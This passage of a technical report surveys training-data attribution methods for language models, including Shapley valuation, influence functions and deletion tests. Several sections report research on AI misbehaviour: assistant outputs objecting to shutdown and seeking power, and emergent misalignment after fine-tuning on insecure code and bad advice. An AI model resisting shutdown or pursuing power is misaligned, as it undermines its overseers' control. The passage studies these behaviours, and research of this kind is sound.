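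In-Run Data Shapley can also show when a kind of data was useful. For a mathematical query, papers from the arXiv repository had by far the largest share of the value. General web pages helped during the first few iterations, then had negative values, and finally had values near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that general text helps the model learn basic language early on and matters less later. But the average value of every kind of text shrank as training went on, so a text's value partly reflects when it was used in training.

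The most practical result came from filtering the training data. After a run of 20,000 iterations, about 16% of the texts had negative second-order values for the Pile's validation set. Wang and colleagues removed these texts and trained again, and the new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer iterations. Filtering with first-order values worked equally well, and filtering with influence functions worked slightly less well. Some of the removed texts were blank space or meaningless strings of numbers, which a simple rule could have caught, but the experiment did not test such a rule. The 20,000-iteration run needed to score the data was twice as long as the run on the cleaned data, so filtering saves computation only if later models reuse the cleaned data.

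### What the fixed run leaves out

The per-step game uses the parameters from the run on the full data at every step. At step 1,000, for example, a subset starts from parameters that the whole dataset produced. A subset's total utility therefore doesn't measure the performance of a model trained only on that subset, and the values don't predict what would happen if an example were left out of training.

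The earlier example with 1,000 numbers shows how large the difference can be. Over three steps of gradient descent, a single 10 directly adds 0.005, 0.004 and 0.0035 to the fit. If the measurement is the fit itself, the 10's In-Run value is therefore 0.0125. Removing the 10 lowers the final fit by only 0.00675, because later steps undo part of what earlier steps did. In-Run Data Shapley leaves out this correction, which unrolled differentiation includes. The In-Run values of all 1,000 numbers do add up to 3.5, though, exactly how far the fit moved.

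An early text can also receive too little credit. If it teaches a notation that makes thousands of later texts intelligible, the later texts get all the credit for the progress they bring.

Another weakness is that Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW but used formulas that assume plain gradient descent. The values therefore divide up a step that never happened in training. Wang and colleagues found the substitution worked well enough in their experiments and left an extension to Adam for future work. Deng and colleagues later found that the same substitution was the largest avoidable error in approximate unrolling, and derived a correction for that method.

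The queries also have to be available before training starts. This works for a developer with a fixed benchmark but not for someone investigating an unexpected answer from a finished model. A suggested fix is to save checkpoints during training and use them to approximate the values later, but this brings back the problem of choosing checkpoints.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Local Shapley*, compared In-Run values with Shapley values estimated by retraining, using a small graph network that sorts 1,708 scientific papers by subject with the help of the citations between them. The correlation was only about 0.35. A model trained on the 10% of papers with the highest In-Run values was about 40% accurate, compared with 84% for one trained on their own method's choice and 89% for one trained on all the papers. They blame In-Run's dependence on one training trajectory, since papers that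 helped a run on the full data need not make a good training set by themselves. Some disagreement between the two sets of values was inevitable, because In-Run values describe one run and retraining-based values describe an average. Their own method's rank correlation with the retraining-based values was just 0.38, compared with 0.32 for In-Run.

### Learning to predict the values

Other researchers have kept the retraining-based definition and looked for ways to train fewer models. One approach uses the fact that Shapley values are the solution of a weighted least-squares problem. Among all values that add up to $U(D)-U(\emptyset)$, they minimise

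$$\sum_{S}\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}\Big[U(S)-U(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Big]^2$$

where $S$ runs over every subset except the empty set and the full dataset. Sun, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-DataShapley*, train a neural network to solve this problem for all queries at once. The network takes a test input and a label and outputs a value for every training example. Its training loss is the squared error above, on random inputs and subsets, so it never needs to see a true Shapley value. Once trained, it can value the data for a new query in real time.

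Models still have to be trained on many subsets first. Sun and colleagues reduce this work by stopping training after a few passes through the data, or by grouping examples. For 10,000 examples in 100 equal groups, the game for one example has 199 players: the 100 members of its own group and the 99 other groups. On image datasets, they report results 2.5 to 13.1 times as good as those of earlier methods, on a measure of their own. A less favorable outside test, in *Dynamic Shapley Computation* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), found rank correlations with sampled Shapley values of 0.52 for a decision tree, 0.13 for a small image network and 0.03 for the citation network.

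### Leaving out irrelevant examples

Local Shapley, which Yang and colleagues compared with In-Run, reduces the number of players. A nearest-neighbour model's prediction depends mainly on a few nearby examples, and a decision tree's prediction depends mainly on the examples that reach the same branch. If only ten examples matter for a query, the game has 1,024 subsets. Queries with overlapping neighbourhoods share subsets, so the algorithm trains on each subset once and reuses the result.

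For a nearest-neighbour model and 1,000 images of digits, this cut the number of trainings from 1,126 million to 0.9 million and the time from 59 hours to 88 seconds. The results had a correlation of 0.84 with those from ordinary sampling. For the citation network, where Yang and colleagues kept only papers within two links, the time fell from 56 hours to two hours and the correlation was 0.52.

The error depends on how strongly the excluded examples interact with the rest. In a language model, every document changes parameters that all queries use, so no small set is exactly sufficient. For deep networks, Yang and colleagues suggest keeping the examples that the network represents most similarly to the query. This assumes that influential examples resemble the query, but whether they do is one of the things attribution is meant to test. When they chose the wrong neighbourhood for the citation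 network, selecting papers by similar wording instead of by links, the correlation fell to about 0.1.

The same four researchers extended the idea to data that change over time. Their D-Shap algorithm stores each example's value for each query. It estimates the values for a new query from those of similar queries, in a few milliseconds or less. When a new example arrives, it recalculates values only for the queries whose neighbourhoods change. In tests, this took between one and seven minutes, compared with about 20 minutes to eight days for full recalculation. Rank correlations with the full recalculation ranged from 0.46 to 0.88.

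### Valuing whole datasets

Treating each data source as one player reduces the number of players much further. In Tamine and colleagues' approximation for many contributors, a contributor's value shrinks roughly in proportion to $\log I/I$ as the number of contributors $I$ grows. An estimator is useful only if its error shrinks faster than that. With 1,000 contributors, a typical value is about 0.0075 times the contributor's first-order effect on the utility, so an absolute error of 0.01 could be larger than the value.

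Tamine and colleagues tested three estimators against their formula with up to 3,500 simulated contributors, and all three came closer to the formula as the number of contributors grew. For two of them, the theory predicts that the relative error falls only as $1/\log I$, where $I$ is the number of contributors, so going from 100 contributors to 10,000 would halve it. The test took less than a minute because the utility was a simple function of the average data point and involved no model training. Tamine and colleagues also cite a 2025 method that uses arithmetic on language models to approximate Shapley values for fine-tuning data.

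The next table shows the scale of these tests. The correlations are with Shapley values estimated by sampling and retraining on the citation network. They come from two experiments with different designs, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Largest test described | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley | GPT2-small, 124 million parameters | 0.35 |
| Fast-DataShapley | image classifiers | 0.12 |
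| Local Shapley | nearest-neighbour model, 10,000 images | 0.52 |
| D-Shap, new queries | small image and graph networks | 0.63 |
| Formula for many contributors | 3,500 simulated contributors, no trained model | not tested |

Shapley values can be computed exactly when there are very few players. Valuing five data sources takes 31 trained models, or about four months on one A100 if each trains as fast as GPT2-small. Valuing the 16 kinds of text in the Pile takes 65,535 models and about 720 years. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model at $2.75 million, so even the five-source calculation would cost about $85 million at that scale, not counting repeats to average out the effect of the random seed.

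## What have influence scores shown about language models?

Researchers have computed influence scores for language models with tens of billions of parameters, far larger than any whose training data they have valued with Shapley methods. Most attribution evidence about how language models generalise therefore comes from influence scores.

Grosse and colleagues ran the first large study of this kind, scoring pretraining data for four models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their queries ranged from the completion of a sentence about inflation to a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. Their scans of at least 10 million passages covered only part of the pretraining corpus, so they probably missed some passages with higher scores.

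Many of the queries were answers from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models, but the scores describe the smaller, pretrained models. They can suggest why a model was able to give an answer before fine-tuning, but not why the assistant gave that answer instead of another.

### How concentrated is influence?

In a scan of five million passages, the highest scores followed a power law, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than in a bell curve. For the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. That share is large, but the top 1% still includes tens of thousands of passages.

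For eight queries on the largest model, no passage had an influence score above 1, and few scored above 0.1. A score of 1 means that one extra copy of the passage would multiply the probability of the whole response by about 2.7, while a score of 0.1 means it would raise that probability by about 10%. Grosse and colleagues infer that the model learned these responses from many passages together.

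They also checked whether the method would detect copying. For six queries that quoted famous texts, the top-ranked passages always contained the exact words. The top passage for the opening line of *Anna Karenina* scored only 0.009, though, which would be expected if the influence were spread across many copies. The researchers found no clear case of a whole sentence copied from the training data in the assistant's ordinary answers.

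### Larger models and looser matches

In the best-known query, the assistant says that it enjoys living and learning and doesn't consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings with this answer, such as "continue existing", but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about bishops in colonial America. For the largest model, the top passages included a scene in which the fictional computer Hal asks a spaceship's crew why they must leave, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

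The top passages for other queries changed with model size in the same way. One query was about how many hair clips a girl had sold. For the smallest model, a top passage was a court document about clips on a lift that had fallen, while the largest model's top passages included a trigonometry problem and some arithmetic about friendships. Simple factual queries were an exception, because even the smallest model's top passages often contained the required fact.

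This evidence depends mostly on people reading lists of passages. Grosse and colleagues left out passages whose influence came from only a few tokens, and they don't know whether such scores are errors or real effects. They also chose some of the published examples from below the top of the ranking. However, crowdworkers who read the top passages for seven queries found most of them relevant. The researchers checked the scores' accuracy only on models of up to 810 million parameters, so the approximation could explain some of the change with model size.

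A test with translated queries is less open to interpretation. The researchers took the ten most influential English passages for the shutdown query and for a question about water, then translated both queries into Korean and Turkish. For the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translated queries, but their influence grew with model size.

### Layers and word order

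An influence score is the sum of one part from each of the model's layers. Averaged over 50 queries and their top 500 passages, the influence was almost evenly spread through the 52-billion-parameter model. It was less evenly spread for individual queries. Most of it was in the upper layers, near the output, for quotations and simple facts, and in the middle layers for mathematics, code and translation.

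The researchers found more abstract matches when they scored passages using only the middle layers. The inflation query ends with "the Consumer Price Index". The top passages for the lower and upper layers contained that phrase, but the top passage for the middle layers didn't, and instead discussed consumer confidence, trade deficits and personal income. Methods that use only the last layer to save computation may therefore miss the more abstract matches.

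Word order had a surprisingly large effect on influence scores. Grosse and colleagues tested this with an invented fact, which the model could not already know: "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff." They measured how much different training sentences influenced the model's prediction of the name from the rest of the sentence. Training sentences in the same order had high influence, even when reworded. Sentences that began with the name had much less, and deleting the presidency from them made no further difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone.

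The same effect appeared in translation. A passage of English sentences, each followed by its Mandarin translation, scored 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. When the Mandarin came first in each pair, the passage scored 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind these models. The lower layers start processing the words already read, and the upper layers choose the next word. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" adjusts how the lower layers handle the name and how the upper layers predict the office. Answering the query requires the lower layers to handle the office and the upper layers to predict the name. But the experiment measured only influence scores, and training might still teach a model the reversed fact through changes that influence functions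 can't capture.

### Was the assistant planning or imitating?

An assistant that objects to being shut down could be imitating stories about machines or reasoning that it can't pursue its goals once switched off. Grosse and colleagues examined a query of this kind and two others in which the assistant played a dangerous AI. In one, it planned how to make as many paperclips as possible, and in the other, it described its goal as gaining resources and power.

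For the largest model, the top passages for the shutdown query were mostly science fiction, and the top passages for the other two queries were almost all articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The researchers found no near-copies of the assistant's sentences. They infer that the model imitated the behaviour at an abstract level and treat the results as weak evidence against sophisticated planning.

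The evidence is weak because the two explanations don't clearly predict different results. A ranking of passages reveals a few strong sources better than many weak ones, so if a model had learned to plan from thousands of passages, each might have too little influence to rank near the top.

### Reasoning compared with recall

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers or by applying a method. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC influence functions to score five million pretraining documents (2.5 billion tokens). They used 40 factual and 40 reasoning queries for each model. The reasoning queries involved two-step sums for the smaller model, linear equations for the larger one,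 and slopes of straight lines for both.

They first compared the same documents' influence scores across different queries. A document that helped with one slope problem tended to help with others that used different numbers. Scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. Questions that looked like the reasoning problems but needed no reasoning also showed little correlation, so similar wording can't explain most of the effect. The layout of the steps explained some of it.

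Next, they looked for the answers themselves among the 500 highest-ranked documents for each query.

| | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual queries with the answer in the top 500 | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning queries with the answer in the top 500 | 7.4% | 0% |
| Slope queries with a method for finding slopes in the top 100 | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

The methods appeared as formulas or computer code. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites with many programming questions, were about ten times as common near the top of the reasoning rankings as in the corpus. They were similarly common near the bottom, so this kind of text had strong effects in both directions.

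Ruis and colleagues infer that the models learn procedures from many documents and apply them to new numbers. The shared rankings and the slope formulas support this well. The lack of answers in the top-ranked documents is weaker evidence, especially for the slope and equation queries. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic queries, a search of part of the sample found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked documents, so those answers were available but had little influence. For the slope and equation queries, the search found answers to only three steps, and most of the other answers may not have been in the sample.

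The researchers also consider the opposite conclusion, that the models depend on reasoning documents so rare that a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them. They think this unlikely for simple subtraction and multiplication, and point out that the top-ranked documents were clearly relevant. But in the larger model, the top documents held a slightly larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts, which fits poorly with the idea that reasoning draws on a broader set of documents. This difference may be noise, since the highest-ranked document for the most extreme query was unrelated to the question.

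### Text that states a fact and text that makes it more likely

Even for facts, the most influential passage often doesn't state the answer. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then searched the entire corpus, rather than a sample that might have missed some sources, for the origins of 5,415 facts, such as the country where Carleton College is located.

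They used a separate language model to judge whether each retrieved passage stated the fact, and a manual check found error rates of 11% to 13% in its judgments. To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. The last column below shows the average rise over the top ten passages.

| Search method | Mean reciprocal rank of a passage stating the fact | Facts stated in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
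|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54% |
| Gradient similarity | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11% |

TrackStar was much better than word matching at finding text that made the model more likely to produce a fact, but much worse at finding text that stated the fact. In a second test on Wikipedia sentences, the sentences known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while the sentences TrackStar selected raised it by 0.90%.

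The influence test favours TrackStar somewhat, because TrackStar selects passages by their gradients and the test takes a gradient step. The test, like the similar one of LoRIF, measures a passage's effect on the finished model, which may differ from its effect during training.

That difference is one reason the two kinds of text diverge. When a model gives probability $p$ to the correct next token, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $-(1-p)$. If the model already predicts "Germany" with probability 0.98, the gradient's magnitude is 0.02. At a probability of 0.3, it is 0.7, or 35 times as large. A passage from which the model learned a fact early in training can therefore have little effect at the end. TrackStar rescales every passage's gradient to the same length, but this doesn't restore the fact's share of the gradient, because most of the gradient now comes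 from the passage's less predictable words.

Chang and colleagues think this may partly explain why TrackStar's top results stated very common facts, whose two names appeared together in 10,000 or more passages, less often than they stated less common facts. Ambiguous questions in the dataset were another cause.

A passage can also make an answer more likely without stating the fact:

- It can make the answer more common in general. When the model wrongly gave English as the language of the word "Présent", one of the top passages repeated "this entry is only available in English" over and over.
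- It can support a guess from a name. For the question of where Alemayehu Shumye died, the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu. The model correctly answered Addis Ababa.
- It can provide one step of an inference. A passage saying that a writer was born in Amsterdam supports the guess that the writer's native language was Dutch.

Some results were just noise. The top passage for the city where Cadillac was founded was an advertisement for a comics podcast.

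For facts whose two names appeared together in 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top results stated the fact, and another 40% mentioned at least part of one of the names. More of TrackStar's results stated the fact directly as models grew and trained for longer. Chang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more capable models rely more on text that states a fact.

Wrong answers are hard to trace. Of 1,592 wrong answers, 28.5% had a supporting passage among the top ten passages, but many of these were correct answers that the dataset had not listed. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the expected answer was comedian. Most of the other top passages matched only part of a name, which suggests the model was guessing.

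### Averaging scores over kinds of text

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, average influence scores over kinds of text because they consider the scores of single documents too noisy to interpret. They studied OLMo3-7B and its training corpus, Dolma 3, which contains about 1.26 billion documents after deduplication. A labelling system sorted the documents into 24 topics and 24 formats, giving 576 categories. They sampled up to 10,000 documents from each category, 5.68 million documents and 10.5 billion tokens in total, and scored them with TrackStar.

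Averaging 10,000 scores with independent errors makes the error in the mean 100 times smaller than the typical error in a single score. But errors shared by a whole category of documents don't average out. If the method gives a certain style of writing scores that are too high, every document in that style raises the mean.

The queries came from four multiple-choice benchmarks. SocialIQA tests reasoning about people in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge tests reasoning about science. The other two are sections of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, covering the social sciences and STEM subjects. The query gradients came from the model's instruction-tuned version, while the document gradients came from the base model.

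SocialIQA's 576 category scores correlated at most 0.22 with those of the other three benchmarks, which correlated at 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. The scores for social-science knowledge were far more similar to those for STEM knowledge than to those for SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning. Documentation scored highest for the other three benchmarks, while literature, social life and customer-support text helped only SocialIQA.

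Customer-support text about literature was the most extreme category. The table gives its score for each benchmark in standard deviations from the average category. A positive score means that the text supports the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correlation with SocialIQA | Literary customer-support text | Extra accuracy lost by targeted unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1 | +16.00 | 1.60 points |
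| ARC-Challenge | 0.22 | −1.92 | −0.26 points |
| MMLU STEM | 0.09 | −5.75 | 0.20 points |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.06 | −7.31 | 0.17 points |

Matlin and colleagues tested the scores by unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen documents. Within each topic, they made the model forget either the highest-scoring documents or random ones, using three random seeds. The last column gives the median difference in accuracy loss across the 72 comparisons. For SocialIQA, forgetting the high-scoring documents clearly lowered accuracy more, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3 to 2.2 points for the difference. The effect was weak for MMLU STEM and statistically insignificant for MMLU Social Sciences. For ARC-Challenge, forgetting random documents lowered accuracy slightly more.

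So the scores passed this test on one of four benchmarks. Unlearning documents also differs from never training on them, because it pushes the model away from their content and can damage a skill the model learned from other data.

The category averages don't show how much each kind of text contributed in total, either. The largest category in the corpus is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest, but the sample took about the same number of documents from most categories. A rare kind of text can have a high average and still contribute little overall. According to *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026), an article from Ai2, which released the model, the results don't mean that social reasoning can be improved simply by adding more literature.

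Matlin and colleagues repeated the study on two other open models, Comma v0.1 and DCLM-Baseline, each with seven billion parameters and a different training corpus. Targeted unlearning again did selective damage, but the helpful categories changed with the corpus. A developer would therefore have to repeat the analysis for each training corpus. The study of OLMo3-7B alone took the equivalent of about 37,000 hours on one H200 processor.

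### Scoring a concept instead of an answer

A single answer is a poor stand-in for a general trait such as malice or flattery, because its gradient also reflects its topic and wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the loss on the answer with a direction inside the model. Let $a(x;\theta)$ be the activations at one layer for an input $x$, and let $v$ be a vector along which activations increase when the model shows the trait. The measurement becomes

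$$m(\theta)=v^\top a(x;\theta)$$

and the rest of the influence formula stays the same. In this report's sign convention, an example that promotes the trait now has a negative score, because removing it would lower $m$.

Kowal and colleagues also derive two methods that need less computation by dropping parts of this formula. Projection difference compares activations instead of using gradients. It measures how much further along $v$ the training response lies than the model's own response to the same prompt. The vector filter uses only the training response. Suppose the training response has a value of 3.0 along $v$ and the model's own response has 2.9. The vector filter gives 3.0 and marks the example as dangerous. Projection difference gives 0.1, because the model already behaves that way and would learn little from the example.

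| Method | Seconds to score 1,000 examples |
|---|---|
| Influence function | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |
| Projection difference | 142 |
| Vector filter | 57 |

The times for the two gradient methods leave out the preparation of the curvature matrix, so the real gap is wider.

The main experiments concern emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. Kowal and colleagues used four datasets: offensive opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones and trained again. Another language model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic the new models were, from 0 to 100.

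Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the trait on all four datasets, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on each. Training on only the worst 10% to 20% of examples could produce a more evil model than training on everything. The evil score was about 1 after training on the full insecure-code dataset and about ten times as high after training on the selected examples.

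This is stronger evidence than a plausible-looking list because the researchers retrained the models. But the comparison gives Concept Influence an advantage, since its user must already know which trait to look for and have a direction that represents it, whereas an ordinary influence function needs only the bad answer.

The methods that needed less compute did well when the harmful data resembled the test questions, as with opinions and medical advice. They did much worse when training on maths mistakes made the model malicious, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely. A wrong sum doesn't resemble malicious text, so its activations do little to predict the effect of training on it.

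The vector filter, which needed the least computation, worked best on ordinary data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, of which 2% to 3% are toxic. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the filter rated safest gave the same instruction score and an evil score of only 0.8. The filter may therefore be enough for openly toxic text, and the extra computation for gradients makes more sense when harmful examples look harmless.

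## Do the highest-scoring examples really cause the behaviour?

Much of the evidence from influence scores is top-ranked passages that look relevant, but a passage can look relevant without having had any effect. Sindlinger and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing models trained with and without certain sentences, so they knew where a behaviour came from before they looked at the scores.

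### A test with a known answer

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as a point of grammar, and split the training data into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on all the data and another on only the sentences without the property. Keep the queries that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
3. Compute influence scores on the full model for those queries, and count how many of the ten top-ranked sentences have the property.

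Sindlinger and colleagues trained GPT-2-type models, with 125 million or 356 million parameters, on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of English text. They tested four points of grammar:

- Existential sentences: "There are few cars" is grammatical, but "There are all cars" is not.
- Negative polarity items, which are words like "anymore" that usually need a negative: "I'm not playing anymore", but not "I'm playing anymore".
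- Wh-islands, which limit how a question can be ordered: "Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?"
- Reflexive pronouns: "The boy hurt himself", but not "The boy hurt herself".

They ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct version minus their influence on the incorrect one. The two versions share most of their words, so the subtraction removes most of the influence that comes from the topic.

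They also tested facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. To remove a fact, they deleted every sentence that mentioned both names, and sentences that mentioned only one if that name was not too common. The main corpus supported few of the facts in their benchmark, so they trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

The table shows the results for the largest training sets. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the grammar pairs and almost zero on the facts. The last column gives the best of three influence methods, which was K-FAC for grammar and TrackStar for facts.

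| Property | Accuracy, all data | Accuracy, filtered data | Queries kept | Top-ten sentences with the property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential sentences | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 | 86% |
| Negative polarity items | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 | 51% |
| Wh-islands | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 | 50% |
| Reflexive pronouns | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 | 30% |
| Facts, main corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 52 of 601 | 35% |
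| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 261 of 3,221 | 26% |

The scores do find the source, but how often depends heavily on the property, and also on the method. For wh-islands, only 15% of TrackStar's top ten examples had the property, compared with 37% for plain gradient similarity.

BM25 scored 100% on reflexive pronouns, matched the best influence method on wh-islands and did worse on everything else. A word search like BM25 was almost certain to do well on reflexives, because the filter found reflexive sentences by searching for words such as "himself", and the two sentences in each test pair differ only in that word. Word search is less useful for negative polarity items, because those pairs differ in a word like "not", and most sentences containing "not" have no such item.

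### What the other top-ranked sentences contained

Most of the grammar sentences that counted as misses were related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for instance, has no reflexive pronoun, but it could help a model learn to match a pronoun to a male subject. Filter errors probably caused some of the other misses. In a hand check of 100 sentences, the wh-island filter had caught only 62% of the real examples, so the rest stayed in the data and counted against the scores.

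For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten examples on Wikipedia mentioned only one of the two names, and 19% mentioned both. This is partly expected, because sentences with one name are far more common. About 22% were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Some other sentences stated the right relation but with a different answer, such as the capital of Germany when the query was about another country.

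### Doubts about the test itself

Filtering lowered accuracy on facts by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On Wikipedia, the full model alone got 261 facts right, and the filtered model alone got another 158 right. Sindlinger and colleagues suggest that the filtered model gained facts because removing sentences about Warsaw, for example, also makes it less likely to answer "Warsaw" wrongly when asked about other capitals. Chance is another possible cause, because they trained each model only once, with the data in different orders. If chance causes as many facts to be lost as gained, up to 158 of the 261 lost facts may have had nothing to do with the removed sentences. No attribution method could then have traced them to those sentences, so the low figures for facts are hard to interpret.

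For reflexive pronouns and wh-islands, the scores may partly reflect resemblance between sentences rather than cause. With 68 million training tokens, removing the reflexive sentences raised accuracy from 58.1% to 61.7%. Yet the scores were better at finding reflexive sentences for models with small training sets than for the largest one. The researchers also compared queries that depended on the removed sentences with queries that didn't. In nearly every comparison, the scores found sentences with the property more often for the queries that depended on them, but the difference was small for reflexive pronouns and wh-islands.

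The test also used pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, which someone investigating an ordinary answer doesn't have. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked about as well as using the pairs for existential sentences, wh-islands and facts, but much worse for reflexive pronouns and negative polarity items.

### Retraining without the top-ranked sentences

The deletion test in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* works in the opposite direction, starting with the scores and then measuring the effect of deleting the 60,000 most influential sentences that don't display a rule. The researchers ran it for 15 points of grammar on five small language models, trained from different random starting points on about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. Each retraining used the original model's starting point and data order. They measured accuracy on sentence pairs not used to compute the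 scores.

For every rule in every model, deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting matched random sentences. Averaged over the five models, the extra drop in accuracy ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Deleting the influential sentences also lowered accuracy more than deleting sentences chosen by BM25.

Deleting the influential sentences for one rule lowered accuracy on that rule by a median of 11.4 points, but accuracy on any other rule by only 0.3. The deleted sentences scored at most 1.33 times as high as random ones on word overlap with the test pairs, but they shared part of the rule's structure more often, meeting some of its conditions at a median of 4.7 times the random rate.

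This is some of the best evidence that highly ranked data cause a behaviour, because it combines real retraining, several seeds and strong controls. It also suggests that some of the misses in Sindlinger and colleagues' test, such as "The boy hurt his knee", were real causes. But the largest losses were mostly for rules that the models barely knew. One was for a type of question on which the original models were right only 31% of the time, worse than guessing. A loss of 12 points also averages just 0.0002 points per sentence across the 60,000 sentences. The experiment tested them only as a group, so it doesn't show that the sentence ranked first mattered more than the one ranked 50,000th.

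### Deleting, repeating and rewriting

The evidence from fine-tuning is less encouraging. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites negative results from earlier work, including *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Zhe Li and colleagues, 2025). In these studies, deleting examples scored as influential, or giving them more weight, often had little more effect than doing the same to random ones. That could mean the scores pick the wrong examples, or that changing an example's weight is a poor way to change a model. Luo and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations by also changing what the examples teach.

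One study fine-tuned four models with between one and seven billion parameters to examine abstention, or declining to answer a question that has no reliable answer. It ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on the probability of abstaining on 300 such questions. One example at the helpful end was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, with a reply declining to give one. An example at the harmful end was an obscure question about music with a confident reply.

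The researchers took the top 2.5% and the bottom 2.5% of the ranked data. They then deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or kept the questions and rewrote the replies. Some of the new replies were abstentions and others were answers. They kept the data in the same order in every run.

Deleting the highest-scoring examples or doubling their weight had weak and unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction, and other weights didn't help. Rewriting the replies in those examples changed abstention in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting the replies in random examples.

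Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment for refusals of dangerous requests, using the largest of the four models. The table shows scores on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, where a higher score means a safer model. Without any changes to the data, the model scored 0.841.

| Change to the examples | Most helpful | Most harmful | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double their weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
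| Delete them | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Rewrite the replies to refuse | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewrite the replies to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

According to the influence scores, doubling the weight of the helpful examples should make the model safer, and doubling the weight of the harmful ones should make it less safe. Both changes had the opposite effect, though the differences were small enough to be noise.

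Rewriting the helpful examples to comply had by far the largest effect, but much of it didn't depend on choosing the right examples, since rewriting random ones lowered the score about half as much. On a different set of harmful requests, rewriting random examples lowered the score from the unchanged model's 0.792 to 0.346, and rewriting the helpful ones lowered it to 0.334. Rewriting the helpful examples to refuse also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests.

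Successful rewriting doesn't show that the original examples caused the behaviour. Rewriting the reply to a question with no reliable answer can teach a model to abstain, whatever effect the original reply had. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that rewriting doesn't test the influence formula, which predicts only the effect of changing the existing reply's weight. Their results show that influence scores can help find examples worth rewriting, which is a weaker claim than attribution.

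Deleting 2.5% of the data changed grammar but not abstention, perhaps because Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models that had already learned when to abstain. The grammar models, by contrast, learned everything they knew from the corpus under study. Kowal and colleagues did weaken harmful traits by deleting the fine-tuning examples that Concept Influence ranked highest. But half of their fine-tuning examples were bad by design, and those bad examples had introduced the traits.

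### When many examples teach the same thing

Deleting examples can also fail to show that they mattered, because the remaining data contain the same information. Suppose 1,000 training sentences state a fact, and the loss on a query about it is 10 divided by the number of these sentences kept. With all 1,000, the loss is 0.01. Deleting any one raises it by 0.00001, and deleting ten raises it by about 0.0001. Deleting 990 raises it by 0.99, which is 100 times the sum of their separate effects. Each leave-one-out effect is correct, but even all 1,000 together don't show that the model learned the fact from these sentences.

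In *Ablation Based Counterfactuals* (2024), Zheng Dai and David Gifford of MIT studied this limit in diffusion models, which generate images from random noise. They introduced a way to remove a training image's influence by switching off parts of the model instead of retraining it. If each part is trained on only some of the images, switching off every part trained on a given image leaves a model that was not trained on it. Unlike an influence score, this method does not use a straight-line approximation.

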